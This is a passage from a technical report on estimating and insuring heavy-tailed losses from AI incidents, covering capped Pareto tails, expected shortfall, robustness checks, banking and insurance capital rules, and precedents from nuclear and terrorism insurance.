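At the 99% level, v is $504 million when α = 0.74 and $21.5 million when α = 1.5.

| Cap | ES, α = 0.74 | ES, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.88 billion | $58.3 million |
| $100 billion | $6.2 billion | $64.0 million |
| $10 trillion | $24 billion | $64.6 million |
| None | Infinite | $64.6 million |

Any cap above $100 billion gives nearly the same ES when α is 1.5, but when α is 0.74, every tenfold increase in a high cap raises ES by about 80%. Even physical limits on losses leave ES uncertain, since a cap of $800 trillion gives an ES of $78 billion and a cap of $8 quadrillion gives $143 billion.

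Fixing the cap also does not remove the uncertainty about α. An estimate of 0.74 from 55 tail losses has a standard error of about 0.1. With a cap of $10 trillion, ES is $90 billion if α is 0.64 and $7 billion if α is 0.84.

With α still at 0.74 and the cap still at $10 trillion, moving a probability of 0.001 from small losses to a loss at the cap raises VaR at the 99% level from $504 million to $581 million. It raises ES from $24 billion to about $1.02 trillion. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a small enough change in probability would have only a small effect on ES. But a record of 100 incidents would contain none of the added losses about nine times in ten, so an analyst using it would usually miss the change.

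The cap gives losses a finite variance, so we can calculate how many incidents an analyst needs to estimate the mean with a standard error of 10% of its value. The number is 100 times the variance divided by the square of the mean. With α = 0.74, that is about 2,200 incidents for a cap of $1 billion, 58,000 for $100 billion and 1.7 million for $10 trillion. Estimating ES at the 99% level takes slightly more, about 1.8 million for the $10 trillion cap, which is about 90 times the number of entries in the OECD's monitor.

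The number is so large because rare losses make up much of the mean. With the $10 trillion cap, the mean is $251 million, and about a quarter of it comes from losses at the cap, which occur once in 151,000 incidents. A computer can draw 1.7 million losses from an assumed distribution in seconds, but this removes only the error in the calculation, not any error in the assumed α or cap.

### Spreading risk when losses have caps

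For independent Pareto losses with a tail index of 1 or less, holding half of each of two losses is riskier than holding the whole of one. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024) prove in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* that a cap on the losses only partly restores the usual benefit of spreading risk, even though it makes the mean finite.

Suppose an insurer covers half of each of two losses instead of all of one, and each loss is capped at $10 billion. If the insurer's total is $5 billion or less, neither loss can have reached its cap. The caps therefore do not affect the probability that the total exceeds any given amount up to $5 billion, and spreading the risk still raises that probability. VaR also rises, at every level up to the probability that a single loss is at most $5 billion, which is 99.8% for α = 0.74 and a minimum loss of $1 million. At the 99% level, VaR rises from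 $504 million to about $650 million.

The theorem covers a smaller range of levels when the cap is lower or the insurer divides its cover among more firms. With equal shares of 100 losses and the same $10 billion caps, it applies only up to the 96.7% level. With two losses and caps of $1 billion, it applies up to just below 99%, and VaR at 99% falls slightly, from $504 million to $501 million.

The effect on ES depends on whether the cap applies to each loss or to the insurer's total:

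| Position, with a cap of $10 billion | VaR at 99% | ES at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| All of one loss | $504 million | $2.8 billion |
| Half of each of two losses, with a cap on each loss | $650 million | $2.4 billion |
| Half of each of two losses, with a cap on the total | $650 million | $3.2 billion |

Policy limits usually apply to each loss. With these caps, spreading risk lowers the insurer's ES, as it must because ES is convex. An excess-of-loss reinsurance contract can instead cap what the reinsurer pays on a whole portfolio, and limited liability similarly caps the total loss of an insurer's owners. When the total is capped, spreading still makes it more likely to exceed any threshold below the cap, so both VaR and ES rise. Chen and colleagues note that an owner with limited liability can strictly prefer to hold a single loss, even if otherwise risk-averse.

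Their theorem assumes that losses are independent or have a weak negative relationship, whereas AI losses may share a cause. For uncapped losses, Chen and colleagues also prove the result for a mixture of independence and perfect dependence, but found no other natural kind of positive dependence for which it holds. In *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) compare two portfolios, each spread over several losses. The more evenly an insurer spreads a fixed total exposure over independent infinite-mean Pareto losses, the more likely its combined loss is to exceed any given amount. They extend this result to some positively dependent losses and to Pareto losses with an upper bound.

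An insurer of AI risks therefore has to check whether its policy limits are low enough to affect losses at the level that determines its capital. Having a limit on every policy does not guarantee that a larger pool is safer.

### Losses that only look infinite

Recording every loss above M as M puts a lump of probability at the cap. Taleb and Cirillo propose a smoother method for losses that have a very high upper bound H but look as though their mean is infinite. Such a bound leaves almost no trace in the data, because the largest losses on record are far below it. The method works as follows:

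1. Choose the upper bound H and a lower threshold L.
2. Replace each loss Y above L with Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L)), which has no upper bound.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the transformed losses, to obtain the tail index α and the scale β.
4. Convert the fitted distribution back into one for Y, and calculate its mean, VaR or ES.

The transformation hardly changes losses far below H. With H at $10 trillion and a low threshold, a loss of $10 billion becomes $10.005 billion. A loss of $5 trillion becomes about $6.9 trillion, and a loss just below H becomes enormous.

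Taleb and Cirillo call the resulting average the "shadow mean", because it is not directly visible in the data. For losses above L it is

L + (H − L) × e^c × c^α × Γ(1 − α, c), with c = αβ/H.

Here Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function, the integral of t^(−α)e^(−t) from c to infinity. The formula gives a finite value even when α is below 1.

Taleb and Cirillo suggest war deaths as one application, with the world's population as the bound. Suppose that the transformed death tolls of wars with at least 10,000 deaths follow a Pareto distribution with α = 0.5. Half of these wars would kill fewer than 40,000 people. The shadow mean is 15.8 million deaths with a bound of 8 billion, and 8.9 million with a bound of 2.5 billion, the world's population in about 1950. So the shadow mean depends heavily on the bound even where a physical limit exists, and the analyst still has to decide which year's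 population to use.

The upper limit H is harder to choose for dollar losses. With α = 0.74 and a minimum loss of $1 million, the shadow mean is $227 million if H is $10 trillion and $415 million if H is $100 trillion. If the largest recorded loss is $10 billion, switching between these limits changes that loss by only 0.05% in step 2. The fitted α is therefore practically the same, and the data can't be used to determine which limit is right.

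Taleb and Cirillo prefer their method partly because it avoids what they call a "cliff", an abrupt change in the density at the bound. The alternative of truncation removes all losses above the bound and scales up the probabilities of the rest. These are the ES figures at the 99% level for α = 0.74:

| Upper bound | Losses recorded at the cap | Taleb and Cirillo's method | Truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
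| $1 billion | $0.88 billion | $0.73 billion | $0.50 billion |
| $100 billion | $6.2 billion | $5.5 billion | $4.3 billion |
| $10 trillion | $24.0 billion | $21.5 billion | $17.4 billion |

With the same α and scale, truncation gives a lower mean than Taleb and Cirillo's method. In this example, a bound of $10 trillion gives a mean of $185 million with truncation and $227 million with their method. But they write that truncation gives a higher mean, particularly when α is below 1.

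The choice of the bound H changes ES here by a factor of 27 or more, compared with less than two for the choice of method. The smoother method is reasonable, but an analyst should spend more effort justifying H than choosing the method.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Collecting more data does not remove the need for a bound. *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) studies a version of ES that allows for uncertainty about the fitted model. This measure takes the ES of every Pareto distribution with a finite mean, subtracts a penalty for a poor fit to the data, and uses the highest result. ES is 1,001 times VaR when α is 1.001, and it grows without limit as α approaches 1. A long record can make such values of α look very unlikely, but the penalty remains finite. The highest result is therefore infinite for any number of observations, unless the analyst truncates the losses.

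The economist Martin Weitzman had reached a similar conclusion about climate change in 2009, in what he called the dismal theorem. Suppose future growth in consumption follows a bell curve, but we have to estimate its spread from a limited record. Accounting for our uncertainty about the spread turns the bell curve into a Student t distribution, whose tails follow a power law. Very bad growth is still unlikely, but much more likely than under a bell curve.

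Weitzman combined this with the standard assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. As growth gets worse, consumption approaches zero and the value of an extra dollar rises exponentially. The probability of such bad growth falls only as a power, so the expected value of an extra dollar in the future is infinite. More data make the power larger, but the exponential still eventually outgrows it. Taken literally, the theorem implies that people today should give up almost everything to pass on a little more to the future. Chen and colleagues cite it as a case in which ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails.

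A floor under future consumption makes the expected value of a future dollar finite. Suppose an extra future dollar is worth 1/C² dollars today, where C is future consumption as a share of today's. If consumption can't fall below 1% of today's level, a future dollar is worth at most $10,000. With a floor of 0.1%, it is worth up to $1 million. A 1-in-10,000 chance of falling to the floor therefore adds $1 to the expected value of a future dollar in the first case and $100 in the second. Weitzman based his own bound on the value that society places on its survival, and proved that the expected value of a future dollar grows without limit as the value placed on survival does.

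William Nordhaus replied in 2009 that the theorem holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the value of extra consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Robert Pindyck argued in 2011 that if that value has an upper limit, a heavy tail does not by itself justify greater spending than a light one.

The replies are right that an infinite expected value does not justify unlimited spending, and Weitzman did not take the infinity literally either. He was more concerned that the answer depends on a bound that nobody knows how to set. Nordhaus and Pindyck show that a bound makes the calculation possible, but they do not provide an agreed value for it. Choosing M for a Pareto loss with α below 1 presents the same difficulty.

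The dispute also shows why a physical limit on losses may not be enough to prevent an infinite result. In Weitzman's model, people can't lose more than all of their consumption, but the result is still infinite because of the value placed on the last of that consumption. An analyst who converts deaths into dollars has a similar problem, because the world's population limits the number of deaths but no physical limit applies to the dollar value of each one.

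## Testing an estimate before relying on it

An estimate of ES can depend on a single incident, a threshold or an assumed cap, so an analyst should change each in turn and see how far the estimate moves. It helps to decide beforehand how large a move would change a decision, such as what premium to charge or whether to release a model. In the table, an estimate fails a check if it doubles or halves.

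| Check | What to compute | Failure | What to do then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove the largest loss | ES without it | ES halves | Verify that loss and report both figures |
| 2. Add a larger loss | ES with a new loss ten times the largest | ES doubles | Treat the plug-in estimate as a low one and fit a tail |
| 3. Vary the tail threshold | α and fitted ES from the top 1%, 5% and 10% | Fitted ES doubles, or the interval for α includes 1 | Report the range and rely on VaR |
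| 4. Vary the cap | Fitted ES with caps ten times higher and lower | ES keeps rising with the cap | Find outside evidence for the cap or drop ES |
| 5. Resample | ES in several thousand resamples | The interval spans a factor of two or more | Collect more losses |
| 6. Contaminate the data | The probability of an extreme loss that would double ES | The record cannot rule out that probability | Add a stress scenario |
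| 7. Vary the dependence | VaR and ES of the total, for independent losses and for losses that strike together | Either figure doubles | Plan for the worse case |

### A record of 1,500 incidents

Suppose a record contains 1,500 incidents. The largest loss is $1.5 billion, the second largest is half of that, the third largest is a third of it, and so on down to $1 million. These losses follow a power law with α of about 1. VaR at the 99% level is $94 million. ES at the same level, the average of the 15 largest losses, is $332 million.

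Removing the largest loss lowers ES by 28%, to $238 million, so the estimate passes the first check. Adding a $15 billion loss instead raises ES by about $1 billion, to $1.32 billion, while VaR rises only to $100 million. A loss that large is quite plausible. If α is 1, there is about a one in ten chance that the next 1,500 incidents will include one at least as large.

The third check replaces the plug-in estimate with a fitted power law:

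| Losses in the tail | Hill estimate of α | Fitted VaR at 99% | Fitted ES at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.10 | $94 million | $1.1 billion |
| 75 | 1.03 | $94 million | $3.4 billion |
| 150 | 1.02 | $96 million | $5.9 billion |

A Hill plot of these estimates would look reassuringly flat, but the fitted ES changes by a factor of more than five. With 75 tail losses, the 95% interval for α runs from 0.80 to 1.26. ES is infinite when α is 1 or less, so the true ES could be infinite.

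For the fourth check, we can set α to exactly 1. If VaR is v and the cap is M, ES is v × (1 + ln(M/v)). Under the power law, v is $100 million.

| Cap | ES at 99% | Share of ES from losses above $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $561 million | 52% |
| $100 billion | $791 million | 66% |
| $1 trillion | $1.02 billion | 73% |
| $10 trillion | $1.25 billion | 78% |

Each tenfold increase in the cap adds $230 million to ES. This is a smaller effect than the 80% increase for α = 0.74 in the previous section, but ES still keeps growing as the cap rises, without limit. Most of ES also comes from losses larger than any on record.

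### Why resampling misses the largest events

The usual way to measure sampling error is the bootstrap. The analyst draws 1,500 losses at random from the record, allowing repeats, computes ES, and does this several thousand times. For the invented record, the standard error is about $110 million, which gives a rough 95% interval from $115 million to $550 million. That is too wide to pass the fifth check, but it still suggests that ES is well below $1 billion.

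If the losses follow a power law with α = 1 and no cap, the true expected shortfall (ES) is infinite. The bootstrap cannot show this, because no resample contains a loss above $1.5 billion.

The same thing happens when one rare event dominates a finite ES. In the earlier example, a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss adds about $10 billion to the true ES. A record of 1,500 incidents has an 86% chance of containing no such loss, in which case no bootstrap resample contains one either. If the record contains one, the plug-in estimate jumps to about $67 billion, and the bootstrap interval runs from a few hundred million dollars to about $200 billion.

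An analyst can instead draw new losses from a fitted power law, which produces losses larger than any on record. Henderson and colleagues also extrapolated beyond the record when they estimated return periods for cyber events, because they refitted a power law to each resample. But the fitted α then determines how often the largest losses occur.

A record without catastrophes is better used to calculate an upper limit on their probability. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, gives the standard formula. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 1,500 incidents, the limit is about 1 in 500. If $1 trillion losses occurred that often, they would add about $200 billion to ES. Lowering the limit to 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995 incidents without a catastrophe, all from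 the same conditions as future incidents.

This limit also sets a standard for the sixth check. An extreme loss raises ES at the 99% level by about 100 times the product of its probability and size, so ES in the invented record would double if a $100 billion loss had a probability of 1 in 30,000 or a $1 trillion loss had a probability of 1 in 300,000. The record cannot rule out either possibility, because it cannot rule out any probability below 1 in 500. It can rule out a doubling only for losses below about $1.8 billion, barely more than the largest loss it contains.

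### How far bad data can move the estimate

Contamination is only one kind of data error. Wang and colleagues derive a bound that covers errors of any kind, using the Kantorovich distance from the previous section. Let P be the true loss distribution and Q the distribution that actually produces the data. Their main theorem, in its simplest form, assumes that changing the losses in a record never changes the estimate by more than K times the average change per loss. Then, for any number of incidents,

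distance between the distributions of the estimate under P and Q ≤ K × distance between P and Q.

For ES, K is the factor 1/(1 − p) from the previous section, which is 100 at the 99% level. The proof replaces the losses drawn from P with losses drawn from Q, one at a time. In a record of n losses, each replacement moves the distribution of the estimate by at most K/n times the distance between P and Q, so replacing all n moves it by at most K times that distance.

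This bound applies to errors and samples of any size, unlike Hampel's definition of robustness, but it requires the losses to be independent draws and, for ES, both distributions to have a finite mean. For measures that react more strongly to the tail, Wang and colleagues use a distance of order q, which gives more weight to errors among large losses and requires a finite average of X^q. Their index of quantitative robustness is one divided by the smallest order for which the bound holds. It is 1 for the mean and ES, and ½ for a measure they build from a quadratic utility function.

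The bound is useful for ordinary recording errors. If the recorded amounts are wrong by $500,000 on average, the estimate of ES at 99% moves by at most $50 million on average. The bound is less helpful for a missing catastrophe. For the 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss, it is $10 billion. The average change in the estimate is about that large, but the estimate doesn't change for most records and changes by far more for the rest. The analyst also needs the distance between P and Q, and cannot get it from a record without catastrophes.

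### The worst case among nearby distributions

Another approach is to report the highest VaR or ES among all distributions close to the fitted one. This is called distributional robustness, and it protects the estimate from a wrong model. Yuen, Stoev and Cooley (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Inference for Extreme Value-at-Risk*, distinguish it from ordinary statistical robustness, which protects an estimate from outliers in the data.

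*Robust quasi-convex risk measures and applications* (Centrone, Hitaj and colleagues, 2026) defines the worst-case version of a risk measure as its highest value over an "uncertainty set" of alternative losses. The choice of set affects whether spreading risk lowers the measure. With suitable sets, even worst-case VaR is never higher for a mixture of two positions than for the riskier of the two. But one of the simplest sets, in which the loss in each outcome can change by up to a fixed amount, does not meet the paper's condition for this result.

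For a set containing every distribution within a Kantorovich distance r of the record, the worst-case ES is

ES + r/(1 − p).

The bound from Wang and colleagues rules out anything higher, and adding r/(1 − p) to every loss in the worst 1 − p of cases reaches it. The worst case for VaR instead raises the smaller of the 15 largest losses to a common level. These are the results for the invented record:

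| Radius r | Worst-case VaR at 99% | Worst-case ES at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $147 million | $342 million |
| $1 million | $305 million | $432 million |
| $10 million | $1.32 billion | $1.33 billion |

A new $15 billion loss hardly changed VaR, but a radius of $1 million more than triples it, because the set includes cases in which many of the largest losses are understated at once.

The radius r is now the most important assumption. With a radius of $1 million, a $1 trillion loss can have a probability of only about 1 in a million. Raising that probability to 1 in 10,000 requires a radius of about $100 million, which raises the worst-case ES to more than $10 billion. Choosing r therefore requires the same judgement about rare catastrophes that the method seemed to avoid. If the true mean is infinite, the true distribution is infinitely far from every finite record, so no finite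 radius can include it.

### When several firms suffer losses together

Yuen and colleagues apply the worst-case approach to dependence between losses. They consider d losses with the same tail index α and scale, and compare the VaR of the total with the VaR of a single loss as the level approaches 100%. When α is at least 1, the ratio lies between d^(1/α), if extreme losses occur separately, and d, if they all occur together. For ten firms and α = 1.5, the VaR of their total loss is between 4.6 and 10 times that of one firm.

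That range is much narrower than the one Embrechts and colleagues found for ten such losses at the 97.5% level, where the highest VaR was 13 times the lowest. Yuen and colleagues assume that the joint pattern of extreme losses becomes stable far out in the tail, and this excludes many of the worst arrangements. An analyst who uses the narrower range should state that assumption.

When α is below 1, the order reverses, and independent losses give the higher VaR. With α = 0.74, the VaR for ten firms is 22 times that of one firm if their losses are independent, but 10 times if the losses always occur together. An analyst who assumed complete dependence to be cautious would underestimate VaR by more than half if the losses were independent.

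Adding one more number, the extremal coefficient, can narrow the range considerably, even for 100 losses. The coefficient is the chance that at least one firm has an extreme loss divided by the chance that a particular firm does. It runs from 1, when extreme losses always occur together, to the number of firms, when they occur separately. An analyst can estimate it from data or ask an expert to set it. For firms that share an AI model, it is sensible to test a value near 1 even if their past losses look unrelated.

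Safeguards can fail together too. If one fails 10% of the time and another 20%, both fail at once 2% of the time if their failures are independent, but up to 10% of the time if they are not. Srivastava recommends using the full range unless there is evidence of independence.

### Trimming the largest losses

The largest losses affect the estimate most, and their recorded amounts are often the least reliable. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, studied the consequences using the Advisen database of cyber losses. They kept 3,792 of more than 132,000 events, each with a known dollar loss and complete information about the company, and grouped them by industry. They warn that losses of $1 billion or more are often rounded, and that some include awards that nobody will ever pay in full.

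The first estimates of α were extremely low. For finance and insurance, six methods gave values between 0.11 and 0.28. But these fits start from the smallest loss in the industry, $10, so they describe the whole distribution more than its tail.

Peters and colleagues then used a trimmed Hill estimate, which leaves out a chosen number of the largest losses and gives the largest remaining loss extra weight to compensate. With 15 tail losses in the invented record, trimming the $1.5 billion loss changes the estimate of α only from 1.10 to 1.08. Deleting that loss and using the ordinary formula would raise the estimate to 1.28 and lower the fitted ES from about 11 times VaR to about 4.5 times.

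In the Advisen data, trimming raised α above 1 for the finance and insurance sector and for administrative services. In the information, professional services and public administration sectors, the tail often still looked heavy after trimming, but the estimates depended strongly on the number of losses trimmed.

To see what this meant for insurance, they calculated the most a risk-averse company with $1 billion of wealth would pay for insurance covering up to $100 million per loss. Trimming lowered that premium by up to 86% in finance and insurance, 93% in administrative services and more than 99% in each of the other three industries. Cyber risk could therefore look affordable or far too expensive to insure, depending on how much the analyst trusted the largest losses.

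Dependence between industries had less effect on the price. For a portfolio of all five industries, four ways of estimating correlation gave quarterly premiums within about 8% of each other. For quarterly losses, pooling the industries still raised VaR to between 1.5 and 1.9 times the average of their separate VaRs.

Trimming can remove the catastrophes the analyst is trying to measure. In the information industry, a single $5 billion loss makes up about 62% of the total from 668 losses. Removing that loss improves the estimate if the $5 billion figure is wrong, but discards most of the harm if it is right. The analyst cannot tell whether the figure is right from its size alone.

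An analyst should exclude a loss only because of evidence about that loss, such as a settlement far below the original claim. If the amount is merely uncertain, using a low and a high value is better than deleting the loss. Trimming is easier to defend when estimating α than when calculating ES, and an analyst who trims to estimate α should still include the far tail when calculating ES.

### Whether to report a tail figure

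An estimate that fails most of these checks may not be worth reporting. Srivastava's framework, published in November 2026, allows VaR or ES only where "a defensible loss distribution exists". Otherwise the analyst reports bounds and stress scenarios. A stress scenario describes a severe but plausible event, such as the failure of a component that many systems share, and lists its assumptions and the resulting loss without giving a probability. Every severe or irreversible consequence needs at least one scenario. Without one, it remains unclear whether the organisation could withstand such an event, even if the expected loss is low.

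This rule prevents false precision, but Srivastava has not tested whether it leads to better decisions, and giving no tail figure creates problems. Without a probability, an insurer cannot set a premium from a scenario, and a regulator cannot compare a likely $1 billion loss with an unlikely $100 billion one. Nobody can later check whether the analyst judged the risk correctly. People who have to decide anyway will probably assume a probability without writing it down.

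A reasonable compromise is to report VaR at levels the record can support, along with stress scenarios and the highest probability of each that the record cannot exclude. If the analyst also reports ES, three facts should accompany it:

- the interval for α, with the threshold and the number of tail losses behind it;
- the cap and its source, whether a contract, a physical limit or the analyst's own assumption;
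- the share of the estimate that comes from losses larger than any on record.

For the invented record, the expected shortfall (ES) at the 99% level would be $1.02 billion if losses are capped at $1 trillion, as the analyst assumed. About 73% of that would come from losses larger than any on record. The 75 losses above about $20 million give an interval of 0.80 to 1.26 for the tail index α. Across that interval, ES would range from $450 million to $2.75 billion if value at risk (VaR) stayed at $100 million.

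## How insurers and banks handle losses with heavy tails

An analyst can report a range for Expected Shortfall (ES), but an insurer or bank has to hold a definite amount of capital. Regulators therefore specify which risk measure to use, at what level and over what period.

### What the rules require

| Rule | Measure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Solvency II, for EU insurers | VaR at 99.5% | One year |
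| Swiss Solvency Test, for Swiss insurers | ES at 99% | One year |
| Basel standard for banks' market risk | ES at 97.5% | 10 days, scaled up to as many as 120 |
| Basel standard for defaults in banks' trading books | VaR at 99.9% | One year |

The Solvency II rule, in EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, applies VaR to an insurer's own funds, roughly its assets minus its liabilities. An insurer that just meets the rule should lose all those funds in no more than one year in 200. The calculation has to include "all quantifiable risks", which leaves open what to do about a risk that nobody can quantify.

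The Swiss Federal Council's insurance ordinance, *Verordnung über die Beaufsichtigung von privaten Versicherungsunternehmen* (2023), requires an insurer to hold enough capital today that, across the worst 1% of outcomes, its average capital a year from now is not negative. A fact sheet from the Swiss regulator, FINMA's *The Swiss Solvency Test* (2018), describes the aim as surviving a once-in-a-century event. That corresponds to VaR at 99%, which is a less strict requirement than the ordinance's.

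The EU rule in effect uses the median loss in the worst 1% of years, and the Swiss rule uses the average loss in those years. FINMA's *Swiss Solvency Test (SST)* describes the two systems' principles as equivalent. If losses follow a bell curve centred on zero, the Swiss figure is only 3% higher than the EU figure. For Pareto losses, it is 1.9 times the EU figure when α is 1.5 and 5.9 times when α is 1.1. At α = 0.74 the Swiss figure is infinite, although the EU figure is still finite.

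Few Swiss insurers now rely on their own models. FINMA's *SST 2024 Survey* (2024) covers 131 companies, of which 17 used an internal model for at least one kind of risk other than natural catastrophes, down from 61 in 2017. Another 17 companies in 2024 used the regulator's standard model for everything except natural catastrophes.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* bases banks' expected shortfall (ES) for market risk on the most severe 12 months in a record that goes back at least to 2007. A year has about 250 trading days, so a bank that uses past price changes directly averages the losses from roughly the six worst. A bank with too little price data uses a stress scenario instead. If its supervisor rejects the scenario, the bank has to assume the maximum possible loss, which for a bond it owns is the bond's full value.

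According to the standard for defaults, banks cannot directly test a 99.9% one-year model against results, so they have to rely on stress tests and other indirect checks, which must include events worse than any in the past. But here too, a bank cannot lose more on a bond than the bond is worth, whereas operational losses have no such cap.

### Why regulators withdrew banks' operational-risk models

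Operational losses, such as those from fraud, staff errors, failed systems and lawsuits, have more in common with AI losses than losses from falling share prices do. Under the Basel II rules of 2004, a bank with its supervisor's approval could calculate its own capital for operational risk, equal to the 99.9% VaR of its total loss in a year. A yearly loss above that level should occur about once in 1,000 years, yet the rules required only five years of the bank's own data. Banks supplemented this with data on losses at other banks, expert scenarios and assessments of their own controls. Most then fitted one distribution to the number of losses in a year and another to their size, and simulated the yearly total.

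In 2004 Marco Moscadelli of the Bank of Italy analysed more than 40,000 losses that 89 banks had reported to the Basel Committee. He fitted generalised Pareto distributions to the losses in eight business lines to get the estimates cited earlier, and six of the eight were below 1.

If a bank has n heavy-tailed losses a year, the largest dominates the worst years, so VaR at 99.9% for the yearly total is close to the amount that a single loss has a 0.001/n chance of exceeding. For Pareto losses, this is θ × (n/0.001)^(1/α). The table applies the formula to four of Moscadelli's estimates, assuming 100 losses a year of at least $10,000 each:

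| Business line | Tail index α | VaR at 99.9% for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial banking | 0.72 | $88 billion |
| Payment and settlement | 0.81 | $15 billion |
| Retail banking | 0.99 | $1.1 billion |
| Asset management | 1.18 | $170 million |

These are illustrations, not Moscadelli's own capital figures, because his estimates of α apply only above much higher thresholds. But they show how sensitive the method is to α. The difference of 0.09 between the first two rows changes VaR by a factor of six.

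Johanna Nešlehová, Paul Embrechts and Valérie Chavez-Demoulin examined the consequences in *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk* (2006). One is that the business line with the heaviest tail determines most of the bank's capital, as in the table, where commercial banking accounts for 84% of the total. Another is that VaR for the combined loss can exceed the sum of the separate VaRs.

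They also warned that an apparent infinite mean can come from mixing different kinds of loss. Suppose a line has 100 losses a year of at least $10,000 each, with α = 2. The one-year VaR at 99.9% is about $5 million. If 1% of the losses instead come from a source with α = 0.7, VaR rises to nearly $200 million. Five years of data would contain about five losses from that source, too few to estimate its α.

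In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed withdrawing the internal models, and in December 2017 it adopted a standard formula to replace them. It said the models were too complex and banks' methods varied too widely for their results to be compared, which had undermined confidence in capital ratios. It also said some banks' capital had fallen short of their losses in the financial crisis, and that losses from misconduct and weak controls were hard to model. The Committee did not cite infinite means, but they help explain why banks' results differed so much. When a small change in α multiplies the estimate, two competent teams can reach very different figures from similar losses.

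The new formula does not estimate a tail at all. It starts with a component B, which is 12% of the first €1 billion of a measure of the bank's income, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above that. For all but the smallest banks, it then multiplies B by

ln(e − 1 + (L/B)^0.8),

where L is 15 times the bank's average yearly operational loss over the past ten years. Take a bank with €10 billion of income on this measure and average losses of €98 million a year. B and L are both €1.47 billion, the multiplier is 1, and the bank needs €1.47 billion of capital. If one more loss of €10 billion occurs, the requirement rises to about €3.2 billion, less than a third of the new loss. After ten years the loss drops out of the average. National regulators can also fix the multiplier at 1, as the EU has done, and past losses then have no effect.

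Unlike the models, the formula gives comparable and fairly steady results, but the Committee gave up measuring how bad a bank's worst operational loss could be. A regulator of AI developers could adopt a similar formula today, perhaps based on revenue or usage, but its coefficients would be policy choices rather than estimates of risk.

### Pricing a loss with a contractual cap

Insurers can make a cap true by writing it into the policy. Suppose a policy covers $100 million of loss above the first $50 million. The insurer pays nothing for a loss of $50 million or less, and it pays $100 million for any loss of $150 million or more. This slice of the loss is called a layer. The average payment per incident is

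∫ P(X > x) dx, with x running from $50 million to $150 million.

For Pareto losses with a minimum of $1 million, the integral is about $3.5 million per incident when α is 0.74 and $0.12 million when α is 1.5. A real premium would also include expenses and the cost of the insurer's capital. The price is the same whether the largest possible loss is $1 billion or $10 trillion, because the insurer's payment stops growing once the loss reaches $150 million.

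The price still differs by a factor of 29 between the two values of α, mostly because of how often losses reach the layer. When α is 0.74, 5.5% of incidents exceed $50 million, and the insurer pays an average of $64 million on each of them. When α is 1.5, only 0.28% do, and the average payment is $42 million. If the insurer knew how often losses exceed $50 million, the price would be only about 50% higher at the lower α than at the higher one. That frequency is also far easier to estimate from incident records than the size of the worst possible loss.

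The layer's price is also less sensitive to ordinary errors in α. Raising α from 0.64 to 0.84 lowers the price from $5.5 million to $2.2 million, a factor of 2.5. The same change lowers ES at the 99% level by a factor of 13 when the modelling cap is $10 trillion. An insurer can charge extra for the uncertainty in the layer's price, provided customers will pay.

### Many policies with one cause

An insurer can pay more than the per-incident limit in a year, because a customer may have several incidents. An aggregate limit caps the total for the year. If the policy above had an aggregate limit of $200 million, five losses of $150 million each in one year would cost the insurer $200 million instead of $500 million.

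The policy also has to define what counts as one incident. Suppose a faulty dataset causes an AI system to make ten errors that cost $40 million each. The insurer pays nothing if these are separate incidents, because none of them reaches the layer, but it pays $100 million if they are a single $400 million incident. If each error cost $150 million, counting them as one incident would reduce the insurer's payment from $1 billion to $100 million. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the two towers of the World Trade Center were one incident or two. They suggest that AI policies should state which losses belong together, since the usual tests of time and place work poorly for software.

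Neither kind of limit caps an insurer's total payout across all its customers. Insurers control that total in three ways. They exclude causes of loss that could affect many customers at once. They buy reinsurance, though Solvency II gives credit for this only if the insurer accounts for the risk that the reinsurer fails to pay. And they use catastrophe models to estimate how much they could owe after a single event.

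A catastrophe model for hurricanes simulates thousands of possible years of storms, estimates the damage to each insured building, applies the terms of each policy and adds up the payments. The insurer can then find the total it should expect to exceed once in 100 or 250 years. Weather records and physics constrain the simulated storms. Where such evidence is missing, the insurer can still use the model to see which policies one event could affect, but the probabilities are only as reliable as the model's assumptions.

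### Nuclear accidents and terrorism

For some risks, private cover has developed only with the state involved. The Price-Anderson Act divides the cost of an American nuclear accident into tiers. Conventional insurers cover the first, which Trout and colleagues put at about $500 million. The nuclear industry collectively pays the second, about $13 billion. Trout and colleagues assign everything above that to the government, although the Act limits the industry's liability and commits Congress only to take whatever action it considers necessary to compensate the public, without setting money aside in advance.

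Nuclear insurance is the most encouraging precedent for AI. Trout and colleagues report that by the 1970s insurers rated nuclear incidents with remarkable accuracy despite having very little data, and they credit the insurers' inspections and engineering staff. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators created a body that inspects plants and shares incident data, with support from an industry-owned insurer. Serious incidents declined, and insurers kept more of the risk themselves. But nuclear plants change slowly, so inspectors can learn how one design fails before the next arrives. Trout and colleagues put the cycle of development and learning at about 50 years for nuclear plants and eight months for AI agents. They see the short cycle as a chance to learn faster, but it also means that the lessons go out of date sooner.

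Terrorism insurance developed in the opposite order, with the catastrophe first. Before September 2001, many policies covered terrorism at no extra charge. Afterwards insurers excluded it, and airlines and builders could no longer get the insurance their lenders required. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the attacks cost about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, of which only about $56 billion was direct loss of life and property. They attribute most of the rest to fear, and think the withdrawal of insurance made matters worse.

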